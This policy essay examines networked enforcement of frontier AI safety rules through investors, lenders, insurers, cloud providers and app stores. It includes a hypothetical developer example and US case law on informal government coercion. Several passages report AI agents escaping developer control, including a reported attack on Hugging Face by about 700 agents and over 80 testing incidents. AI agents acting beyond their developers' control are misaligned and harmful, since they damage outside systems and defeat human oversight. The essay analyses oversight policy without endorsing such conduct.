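The first row is close to Berk and van Binsbergen's result. They estimate that socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies, which raises those companies' cost of capital by 0.44 basis points (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025)). When they used a trade group's much higher estimate of these investors' holdings, the effect was still only 8 basis points, according to Stanford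 Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*.

Other research finds much larger differences in the cost of capital. A 2019 study cited in Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) found that investors expected an extra 13 basis points of return a month, or about 1.6 percentage points a year, from companies whose environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores were one standard deviation worse. Investors may demand more from such companies because they expect more lawsuits and stricter regulation, so the finding doesn't show that principled sellers caused the difference. If legal risk is the cause, a regulator could raise a developer's cost of capital by making penalties more likely, without persuading anyone to sell on principle.

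The formula also fits private funding rounds poorly, because few investors can supply $10 billion at once. If one of them withdraws shortly before a deal closes, the developer may have to accept worse terms or delay its plans. So refusing to invest new money probably puts more pressure on a developer than selling existing shares, as long as other investors aren't waiting to step in.

### Voting instead of selling

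Investors who keep their shares can try to change the company from inside. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares this strategy, called voice, with exit, which means divestment or a boycott. In their model, voice produces the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, while exit does so only if everybody is significantly socially responsible.

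A shareholder vote can change the whole company at a small cost to each voter. Suppose a safety measure would cost a developer's shareholders $100 million and prevent $1 billion of harm to others. If the measure passed, an investor with 0.001% of the shares would lose $1,000, while society would gain a net $900 million. If she values a dollar for other people at even a tenth of a cent for herself, that gain is worth $900,000 to her, so she should vote yes. If she sells her shares instead, she may give up a good investment while the developer carries on much as before.

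If most investors are purely selfish, however, Broccardo and colleagues find that exit works better than voice, though neither generally achieves the best outcome. Voice also requires investors to have enough voting power. At Anthropic or Meta, even if most outside investors were slightly responsible and voted for the safety measure, they could lose.

Even at companies without a controlling founder, the people whose money is invested often do not vote themselves. Zingales told the journalist Daniela Blei that institutions such as BlackRock own most stocks, which makes it hard for individual investors to pass on their preferences. These institutions have a financial reason to care about some AI accidents, because they own shares in many of the companies that an accident could damage. But they do not bear most of the harm to people, and an index fund cannot easily sell one company's shares.

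### Shareholder proposals on AI

Shareholder proposals on AI have attracted substantial support, but mostly at companies that do not lead in frontier AI. In February 2024, 37.5% of votes at Apple supported a union federation's proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. A similar proposal at Netflix won about 43% that June. Both failed, and such votes are usually advisory, but a large minority can still embarrass directors into disclosing more.

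Companies gained an easier way to exclude shareholder proposals before the 2026 proxy season. In November 2025 the SEC said its staff would stop giving substantive answers to most company requests to leave proposals off the ballot. A company could instead state that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, and the staff would not object. Shareholders can sue to restore a proposal, but few will pay lawyers to get an advisory vote.

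### Anthropic's need for money

Anthropic's operating loss is small for its size, but its future payment commitments are very large. The operating loss was $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. Even without those payments, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

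Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. That could cover operating losses at the third-quarter rate for more than 50 years, but it is only about 15% of the commitments. If investors refused to give Anthropic new money today, they would probably not force it to change anything this year. The refusal would hurt more as the large bills came due, unless revenue had grown enough to pay them.

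Cloud companies also borrow to build data centres that AI developers rent. A bank that finances one may not know which developers it depends on for repayment, and that makes it less useful as an enforcer.

### Whether dependence gives investors power

Investors have the most power over a developer before they hand over their money. Afterwards, they share its interest in growing. An investor with $10 billion of shares loses $500 million if a delayed release lowers the share price by 5%. Lenders are more cautious in principle, since they gain nothing from rapid growth beyond repayment and can lose everything they lent in a disaster, but they also need the developer to keep earning so that it can repay them.

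Long-term spending commitments make slowing down more expensive. If Anthropic's commitments fell due evenly over ten years, they would cost about $245 million a day, whether or not the company released a new model. A developer in that position and its investors both have a strong reason to resist a safety pause.

Two episodes at OpenAI suggest that investors have used their influence mainly to protect the business. When the nonprofit's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, investors had no seats on the board, but several pressed for his return. He was back within five days, after nearly all the employees had threatened to leave, which probably mattered more than the investors' pressure. In 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure to be more like an ordinary company by the end of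 the year. The condition did not address the safety of OpenAI's models.

Public examples of large financings whose terms depend on a frontier developer's safety are hard to find, but lenders could copy sustainability-linked loans, in which the interest rate depends on whether the borrower meets environmental or social targets. If a developer borrowed $10 billion and paid 0.05 percentage points less after passing an independent safety audit, it would save $5 million a year. This might pay for the audit but would not persuade the developer to delay an important model. A clause that let the lender demand early repayment after a serious violation would be much more powerful, but a lender would hesitate to use it if repayment could bankrupt the borrower.

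### OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety terms from OpenAI in 2025 because the company needed both officials not to object to its restructuring. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and both had authority over its charitable assets. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)).

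OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and worked with her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta. OpenAI then agreed to keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these terms:

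- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- Senior managers are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
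- The foundation must give 21 days' notice before consenting to certain major changes, such as a change of control. The attorney general can hire experts to review them at the foundation's expense.
- The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes.

SoftBank had already made up to $20 billion in new money conditional on the restructuring, so Bonta and Jennings did not have to recruit investors. A state official who can delay a deal has far more influence than one who can only impose a $1 million penalty. But the opportunity was unusual, because an attorney general has no similar approval to withhold from Anthropic, Google or Meta, which did not begin as charities.

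Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan but still considered it contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The coalition worried most about the overlap between the two boards. By late 2026 all but two of the foundation's 11 directors also served on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners. The second of the two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline for adding one.

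The foundation also has a financial reason to favour speed. It receives extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. Its special powers last only as long as it keeps a particular class of shares, which its own board can give up.

The terms did not prevent the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 AI agents over two and a half days (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack. If so, the company's safety committee could not have halted the attack before that report.

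The state does not seem to have learned enough from the memorandum's regular meetings either. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with mostly public material and refused to give details of every incident. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Delaware has also subpoenaed the company, as Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

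Bonta sued OpenAI and the foundation that is supposed to oversee it on 16 November, under consumer protection and public nuisance law. He wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged violations, and charge each defendant $2,500 per violation. The ordered changes would probably matter more than the penalties, which would total $400,000 if the court counted only the 80 incidents, though it could count many more violations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published detailed reports and dealt constructively with Bonta's office.

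### When a safety failure becomes a securities claim

American law also gives investors leverage over companies that sell shares to the public. If the registration statement contains an important falsehood, people who bought shares in the offering can sue without proving that the company intended to mislead them. For later statements, investors usually have to prove that the company acted with intent or extreme recklessness and that the falsehood caused their loss.

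Alphabet faced such a claim after a technical failure. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, but Google did not tell the public until the Wall Street Journal reported it that October. Meanwhile, Alphabet's filings described such problems as something that might happen. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 a federal appeals court let central parts of the case proceed. In 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million, which was about ten hours of its revenue but 350 times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's frontier AI law.

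A regulator could start a similar sequence by publishing a finding that contradicts what a developer told investors. Suppose a company worth $800 billion loses 2% of its value on the news, and investors who bought at the inflated price bear a quarter of that loss, or $4 billion. If they have a 20% chance of obtaining a settlement worth 5% of their losses, the expected cost to the company is $40 million. A developer might spend that much to avoid misleading investors, but it probably wouldn't delay a major product to avoid a cost of that size.

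The claim can fail for several reasons. An accident does not make earlier statements false, and courts often treat a promise to take safety seriously as too vague to sue over. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence violates the SEC's main antifraud rule only if it makes another statement misleading, so a developer can reduce its risk by saying less. California makes this harder by requiring safety frameworks, which investors can compare with what the developer does.

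The share price may also not fall. If investors think an accident will mostly hurt other people, or that strong demand will outweigh it, they lose little and have no claim worth bringing. The federal appeals court that covers California has held that announcing an investigation does not, on its own, show that a company misled investors. A formal finding helps investors more, especially if it reveals facts the market did not know.

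A developer can avoid much of this risk by staying private. OpenAI, valued at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but said it "may be a while" because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Antifraud law also covers private share sales, but private shares have no daily market price that could fall, and private investors may hesitate to sue a company whose next funding round they want to join.

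The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. This is networked escalation, because the states turned to an agency that can delay a listing, which they cannot do themselves. Their letter concerned conflicts of interest, not catastrophic risks, but a state that had found a safety violation could also write to the SEC if the company's filing omitted the violation.

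Even a successful claim compensates investors, not the people the AI system harmed. The company or its insurers usually pay the settlement, so current shareholders bear much of the cost, while the executives who made the misleading statements often pay nothing.

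## Combining the pressure points

App stores cannot reach a developer's business customers, insurers cover only a small part of a large developer's risk, and most investors want growth. A regulator could offset some of these limits by using several partners in sequence. This works best if the partners decide independently, but in the AI industry a few companies play several of these roles.

### A worked example

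Suppose a developer called Quillon has promised, in its published safety framework, to test every new model for the ability to evade human control and to publish the result before release. It then releases a model without running the test. Running it now and pausing sales to new customers until the result is published would cost Quillon $80 million. The maximum penalty under a law like California's is $1 million.

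In a similar real dispute, the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's frontier AI law at least three times in 2026, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In a framework published in May, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Its reports on later models contain no such tiers. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies, and that a separate framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The group's claim is still only an allegation, but it is based on a comparison of public documents.

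For the first 30 days, the attorney general in the example deals only with Quillon. She writes to the company, identifies the promise and the missing result, asks for a plan, and explains what will follow and when. Quillon should already have published what she needs, because California's law requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. Quillon can end the matter by running the test, publishing the result and adding any safeguards its framework requires. Dialogue can take much longer when more is at stake. Rob Bonta's office spent a year and a half on OpenAI's restructuring before it secured concessions, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

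Quillon could also try to delete the promise from its framework. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The change would not undo the earlier breach, but it would leave the attorney general with no promise to enforce for the next model. Quillon would at least have to explain publicly why it no longer tests whether its models can escape control.

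If Quillon refuses to act, the attorney general spends the next 60 days on a formal finding. She sends Quillon a draft, gives it two weeks to reply, then publishes the finding and sues for the penalty. Publishing the finding brings in journalists and campaign groups. It also gives every later partner the same account of which model Quillon released, which promise it broke and what would fix the breach. She should rely mainly on public documents, because California's law exempts incident reports from public records requests. The law lets her share those reports with legislators, the governor and other government bodies, but does not mention private companies.

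Sixty days would be fast if the breach left no public trace. After the Hugging Face attack, Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued almost four months after OpenAI acknowledged the attack. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's frontier law did not cover the attack. Under that law, a loss of control normally counts as a critical incident only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage. Quillon's breach is easier to establish because a developer can owe the penalty for breaking its own framework even if nobody gets hurt.

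From about day 90, customers and insurers ask Quillon for proof. The attorney general sends the finding to state purchasing officials, who can demand the missing test under their contracts. She also sends it to large private buyers and insurers, who decide for themselves how to respond. Few of them could judge such a test, so they need a short letter from an independent auditor giving the model tested, the method, the date and the result. A satisfactory letter ends this step. If annual contract renewals are spread evenly through the year, only about a quarter fall within 90 days, so the attorney general should allow at least three months for this step.

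App stores and lenders come next, from about day 180. A store will want a court judgment before it rejects Quillon's next update, and would approve the update once the attorney general confirmed the correction. Getting a judgment could take years. Even Anthropic's urgent case against the Department of War took more than five months to reach one in the district court. A lender can act sooner. Once it knows what the dispute could cost Quillon, it can charge a higher interest rate until the dispute ends.

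Suppose Quillon earns $300 million a year in profit from customers who each have a 10% chance of leaving for a year over the missing proof. A lender also adds 0.25 percentage points to the interest rate on a five-year, $5 billion loan. Quillon then expects to lose $30 million from customers and up to $62.5 million in extra interest. With the penalty, the total is up to $93.5 million, so the $80 million correction can now be the cheaper choice.

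If Quillon still refused after a year, the attorney general would ask its cloud providers to limit new computing but keep existing products running. The providers would need a list of Quillon's accounts, including those of its subsidiaries, and an exact computing limit. A provider that withheld promised capacity could face a claim for breach of contract, so it would want a court order or statute to back the request. It could impose the limit within days and would lift it once the attorney general confirmed that Quillon had published the result and added any required safeguards.

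The attorney general could skip steps in an emergency. If Quillon's model were breaking into hospital computers, she should go straight to the cloud providers, because she would have the kind of compelling reason Braithwaite accepts for not starting with dialogue.

### Why the order matters

The partners' measures differ in how fast they work, how closely they target the breach, how easily the partners can undo them, and how much they hurt other people.

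| Measure | Speed | Precision | Reversibility | Harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published finding | Weeks or months | High | Low, since corrections get less attention | Low |
| Customers demand proof or leave | Months | Medium, since they can reject one model | Low once they have switched | Low to medium |
| Insurer refuses renewal | Up to a year | Medium | High | Medium, if victims go unpaid |
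| App store rejects an update | Days | High | High | Low |
| Lender adds conditions | Months, when the developer needs money | Low | Medium | Low |
| Cloud provider limits new computing | Days to impose, months to hurt | Medium | Medium, since lost training time is gone | Low at first |
| Cloud provider suspends all service | Hours or days | Low | Medium | High |
| Chip supplier refuses new orders | Months | Low | Medium, since the developer may lose its place in the queue | Low at first |

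(These are rough judgments.)

Starting with dialogue keeps most disputes away from the more harmful measures. If each of the first four steps settled half the remaining cases, about 6 of every 100 breaches would reach the limit on computing.

Waiting also gives the attorney general time to find her mistakes. Suppose a computing limit would cost a developer $500 million, and her finding has a 20% chance of being wrong at first but only a 5% chance after a full reply and an independent audit. Waiting cuts the expected cost of wrongly punishing the developer from $100 million to $25 million.

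But developers can replace a model before this sequence finishes. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. A year-long dispute about one model could end after most users had moved to another. The attorney general should therefore direct her finding at Quillon's failure to run the test, so that it also applies to any later model released without the test. She should also start slow measures early. In the example, she sues on day 90, long before an app store needs the judgment.

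### Ending the pressure

To make sure the pressure stops once Quillon complies, the attorney general should state in the original finding what Quillon must do, and send a closing notice to everyone who received the finding when Quillon has done it. Each request to a partner should also expire after, say, 90 days unless she renews it, so that a forgotten request doesn't keep hurting a developer that has complied.

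She can reward partial progress by removing the most damaging measures first. Once an auditor has started the test, for example, cloud providers could lift the limit on computing while customers kept asking for the result. But she can't make lost customers return, and a company that has spent months moving to a competitor has little reason to move back. This is a good reason to ask customers to demand proof before suggesting that they leave.

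### The same companies in several roles

The largest suppliers of real developers are often also their investors and competitors, unlike Quillon's partners, which were separate companies. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4% when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that seven chip and cloud suppliers, including Nvidia, its competitor AMD, and TSMC, agreed to buy $26 billion of stock in the listing. A regulator that turned from Nvidia to another chip company could therefore easily find another Anthropic shareholder.

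Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and invested $5 billion in Anthropic in November 2025, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元*, 2026). Anthropic in turn committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

| Role | Google | Amazon | Microsoft | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | At least $121.3 billion from Anthropic by July 2033 | At least $110 billion from Anthropic by April 2036; also serves OpenAI | $30 billion from Anthropic; also serves OpenAI | Minor |
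| Chip supplier | Designs its own | Designs its own | Minor | Largest supplier |
| Shareholder | 13.4% of Anthropic | 14.6% of Anthropic | About 27% of OpenAI, and a smaller stake in Anthropic | Agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic shares in the listing |
| App store | Google Play | Minor | Windows only | None |
| Customer and reseller of Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a reseller |
| Rival models | Gemini | Nova | MAI | Nemotron |

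(Amazon and Nvidia have also invested in OpenAI.)

Anthropic says in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Their shareholdings give them a reason to protect the company. Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion at the offering price, so a safety dispute that reduced Anthropic's value by 5% would cost Amazon about $8 billion.

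Microsoft has a similar reason to protect OpenAI. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue from July to September 2026, about 11% of the company's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue is much higher, at around 70%, according to *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026).

Competition can push these companies the other way. If a limit on computing reduced Anthropic's value by $10 billion, Google would lose about $1.3 billion on its stake. It would still gain overall if Gemini won business worth more than that. A regulator therefore can't judge how strong a finding is by how willing Google is to help.

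Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, but both have influence as resellers. Lichtenberg reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces. A marketplace could stop selling one model to new customers, a much more targeted measure than restricting the whole company's computing.

### When partners fail together

Partners with the same interests tend to refuse together. Suppose one partner has a 20% chance of acting on a finding and another has a 30% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that neither acts is

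0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

Now suppose both follow the same interest, so the first partner acts only in cases where the second does too. The chance that neither acts is then the chance that the second doesn't:

1 − 0.3 = 0.7

The regulator's chance of getting any help falls from 44% to 30%. The difference is larger with five partners that each have a 30% chance of acting. The chance that nobody acts is 17% if they decide independently, but if all five follow the same interest, it is 70%, the same as with only one partner.

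A regulator is sometimes better off when its partners act or hold back together. In the two-partner example, the chance that both act is 6% if they decide independently and 20% if they follow the same interest. If the developer would give in only when both act, the regulator should prefer partners that follow the same interest. If the two losses add up, the developer's expected loss is the same either way. A law that requires every cloud provider to act is a deliberate way to make them act together.

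Braithwaite wants to prevent abuse of power by spreading power among "many semi-autonomous nodes of networked governance", each with enough autonomy that the others cannot dominate it and enough capacity to check them. Few potential partners in frontier AI have both. Amazon and Google have the capacity, but they have billions of dollars at stake. A hospital or a small cloud company is more independent but can do little to check a large developer.

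When a regulator assesses its network of third parties, it should count their separate interests rather than the roles they fill. Google may be a developer's cloud provider, shareholder and app store, but the same interest may drive its decisions in all three roles. An auditor paid by the state, a lender that owns no shares and a large group of hospitals might look less powerful, but they are less likely to all refuse to help enforce a rule for the same reason.

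### Who could coordinate

An attorney general is probably the best coordinator, because the office can demand documents and can credibly announce that a developer has corrected a breach. But the office needs technical help. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, recommends that the state improve its ability to conduct evaluations and ensure that it gets enough information on serious incidents. Without both, an attorney general might struggle to produce a finding that partners would believe.

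Only a legislature can require every cloud provider to act, which would solve the problem of partners refusing together. But legislation is slow, and SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to enactment. An incident can change the politics. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

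Campaign groups can move faster than either, and they are more useful for starting an escalation than for ending one. They can find some breaches in public documents, and they can approach customers and investors without the legal limits that apply to officials. But they can't compel a developer to hand over evidence, and they may keep campaigning after the developer has fixed the problem.

A coalition of states could bring more buyers into the network. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois all have laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. From January 2027, when all three laws are in force, the states could publish joint findings. Their combined maximum penalty for a first violation would still be only $3 million, so the main benefit would be that buyers and insurers in three large states received the same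 request. The states should agree beforehand on who decides whether a developer has complied. If any one state could prolong the pressure alone, the developer would have less reason to satisfy the other two.

### Countermoves

Quillon would recruit allies too. It could offer customers discounts, appeal to federal officials who dislike state regulation, and ask trade associations to support it in court, as some did for Anthropic. Cloud providers that own its shares might also take its side.

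This resistance can be useful. Braithwaite warns that if the only actors able to escalate share the same goal, nobody may check their power, and they may regulate too much. A campaign group, an ambitious attorney general and a cloud provider with a competing model might all welcome a finding against Quillon even if the evidence were weak. If Quillon has allies of its own, the attorney general will need better evidence.

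Users may also move to a less visible developer. Suppose the correction reduces the harm per user at Quillon by a fraction r, but a fraction m of users leave for a model that causes k times as much harm per user as Quillon's did before. Total harm falls only if

m < r ÷ (k − 1 + r)

If the correction reduces harm by 30% and the other model is twice as harmful as the uncorrected one, total harm rises once more than about 23% of users leave. This matters most for widespread misuse, such as fraud, and less for the risk of a frontier model escaping during testing, which depends on what the developer does in its own data centres rather than on how many customers it has.

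Users who download an open-weight model and run it themselves could avoid all of these third parties. Under California's law, developers must publish a safety framework only if their models exceed its computing threshold and their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so smaller developers may not have made any promises that third parties could hold them to.

Even among large developers, those that make detailed promises face the most pressure. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that developers get to decide the rules for themselves. If Quillon loses customers for skipping a test that its competitors never promised to run, other developers will learn to promise less. Customers can reduce this problem by asking every AI supplier for the same test result, whether or not its framework mentions the test.

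## Who holds private enforcers to account

In the Quillon example, the attorney general was right about the missing safety test. If she had been wrong, Quillon could have challenged the state's penalty in court, but its suppliers and customers could have dropped it without a hearing.

When the state sues a developer, the developer learns the allegations and sees the evidence. A judge hears its side, gives reasons for the decision and is supposed to treat similar developers alike. The statute limits the penalty, and a higher court can correct mistakes. A developer cut off by its cloud provider may get none of these protections. Cloud contracts often let the provider suspend a customer it believes has broken the terms, with no right of appeal. The punishment can also be much heavier than the breach deserves because, as Van Loo points out, a private enforcer's main sanction is to stop doing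 business with the offender.

How a developer can challenge a cutoff depends on the government's part in it.

| Situation | Example | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The state compels the supplier | The US rule that makes chip exporters investigate their customers | An appeal against the state's rule or order |
| The state leans on the supplier informally | A sheriff's letter to card companies | An injunction against the official |
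| The supplier acts alone | Amazon Web Services (AWS) suspending Parler | A contract or competition claim, or a new legal right to reasons and an appeal |

The US Constitution's guarantees of free speech and due process bind the government, not private companies. Van Loo notes that courts have refused to treat electric utilities and nursing homes as arms of the state, despite heavy regulation. A developer whose supplier acted without government involvement therefore cannot claim that it was denied due process.

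Informal pressure is the hardest of these situations to police because the official can say that the supplier made its own choice. It can also be hard to recognise. For example, Apple's private threat to remove Grok came during a public campaign by senators, so outsiders cannot be sure how far Apple acted on its own initiative.

### Persuasion and coercion

The leading American case on informal pressure, the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), concerned paperback books. In the late 1950s, the Rhode Island Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth began sending lists of "objectionable" publications to Max Silverstein & Sons, a wholesale distributor. According to the Court's opinion, Silverstein received at least 35 such notices. In them, the commission thanked him in advance for cooperating and usually mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually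 visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done. Silverstein stopped filling orders for the listed books and collected unsold copies from shops.

The commission had no power to ban a book, and it argued that it only gave advice. The Court ruled that it was running a system of informal censorship, with no hearing before it listed a book and no judicial review afterwards. Rhode Island's attorney general admitted that several listed publications were not legally obscene. The Court also let the publishers sue, although the notices had gone only to the distributor. It reasoned that a distributor has little reason to go to court over a few titles, while a publisher can lose its whole investment in a book.

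In June 2015, Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, sent Visa and MasterCard a letter about Backpage, a classified-ads website with an adult services section. Dart had sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost. He told the card companies to "cease and desist" from letting people use their cards to buy ads on Backpage. He cited the federal money-laundering law and asked them to name a contact within a week. A member of his staff had suggested giving the companies "reminders" of their own potential liability. Within two days, both had stopped handling payments for any ad on the site, including legal ones.

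Five months later, a federal appeals court ordered Dart to stop threatening companies that provided financial services to Backpage. Posner (2015) explained in *Backpage.com, LLC v. Thomas J. Dart* that the sheriff was free to denounce the site but not to threaten legal sanctions to suppress its ads. Dart had no authority over the card companies, but he could urge other agencies to investigate them. Visa told the court that it had not felt threatened, though one of its employees had written that messages from the sheriff's office "could easily be taken for blackmail".

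Posner also explained why two huge companies gave in to a county sheriff. Backpage's total revenue in 2014 was $135 million, while Visa and MasterCard had combined revenue of more than $22 billion. Even all of Backpage's revenue would have been only about 0.6% of theirs. A supplier with this little at stake can save itself trouble by dropping the customer, whether or not the accusation is true.

Dart's suspicions about Backpage were largely right. Federal authorities shut the site in April 2018, and its chief executive pleaded guilty to conspiring to facilitate prostitution and launder money. The shutdown came almost three years after the sheriff's letter, a serious delay if people were being trafficked in the meantime. But the federal case required evidence that a court could examine, and the card companies had neither the means nor much reason to examine such evidence themselves.

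The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's superintendent of financial services, had been investigating insurance policies that the National Rifle Association (NRA) endorsed. Some broke state law by covering intentional crimes. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's. The NRA alleges that she offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she sent insurers and banks letters encouraging them to review their ties with the NRA and consider the risk to their reputations. Lloyd's cut its ties in May.

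The justices ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in the opinion that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly" (FindLaw, 2024). An offer to ignore violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. The NRA's insurance was illegal, but that did not excuse Vullo if she used her power to punish the group's advocacy.

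Courts ask whether a reasonable person would take an official's words as a threat of adverse action meant to punish or suppress speech. They often consider the official's tone and authority, how the recipient reacted and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. No single factor is decisive, and the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes the distinctions as fine.

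An attorney general can safely send Quillon's insurers her published finding and say why she thinks it matters. If she also reminds them of their own legal exposure, demands a reply within a week or offers to overlook an unrelated violation, her conduct starts to resemble Dart's or Vullo's. This is a problem for networked escalation, because a formal notice works partly by making a supplier worry more about liability. She should mention liability only if the law imposes it, and describe it accurately.

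Proving that the pressure caused the cutoff can be difficult too. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), decided weeks after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court rejected a suit over federal pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, had likely caused the restrictions on their posts. The trial judge in the Backpage case had similar doubts. Posner thought the judge's approach would permit "foolproof, lawless government coercion", because an official could combine threats with moral criticism and the supplier would then claim to have acted on principle. Both concerns are reasonable, since suppliers do have their own policies but are also unlikely to admit that an official frightened them.

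### When the punished conduct is not speech

These cases may not help a developer that skips a safety test, because skipping a test does not express an opinion. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed in her concurrence in *Vullo* that coercing a third party does not by itself violate the First Amendment. Governments have to coerce people to enforce ordinary laws. Jackson thought the NRA's retaliation claim might fit the facts better than its censorship claim, because the NRA's insurers did not carry its speech the way the distributor in *Bantam Books* carried the publishers' speech to readers.

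To win a retaliation claim, a developer would have to show that an official punished it for something it said, such as criticism of a bill. The official could still win by proving that she would have done the same anyway. Judge Lin found retaliation in Anthropic's case, while the D.C. Circuit rejected the claim in the case before it. Developers may also argue that a chatbot's answers are protected speech. If courts agree, pressure on a supplier to change what a chatbot tells people would resemble *Bantam Books* much more than pressure over a missing test would.

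A developer that proves a violation may still get no money from the official. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2025), the Second Circuit granted Vullo this immunity because the law was unclear on pressure aimed at third parties' "nonexpressive conduct". The court described such a third party as "not a speaker or a speaker's conduit" (quoted in Reason, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to review the decision on 23 February 2026, nearly eight years after Vullo's meeting with Lloyd's (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*).

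The immunity ruling depended on what law the courts had already established when Vullo acted (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). An official who did the same today would have a weaker defence. Courts have also cited the Supreme Court's decision in cases about speakers from across the political spectrum, according to the Bloomberg Government opinion column *The Supreme Court’s Free Speech Warning in NRA Case Matters Now*.

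If the conduct is not speech and the official had no retaliatory motive, a business must usually rely on its right to due process. Under the "stigma-plus" rule, it must show that the government both damaged its reputation and deprived it of some right or legal status. Payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans, tried to meet this test in their lawsuit over Operation Choke Point.

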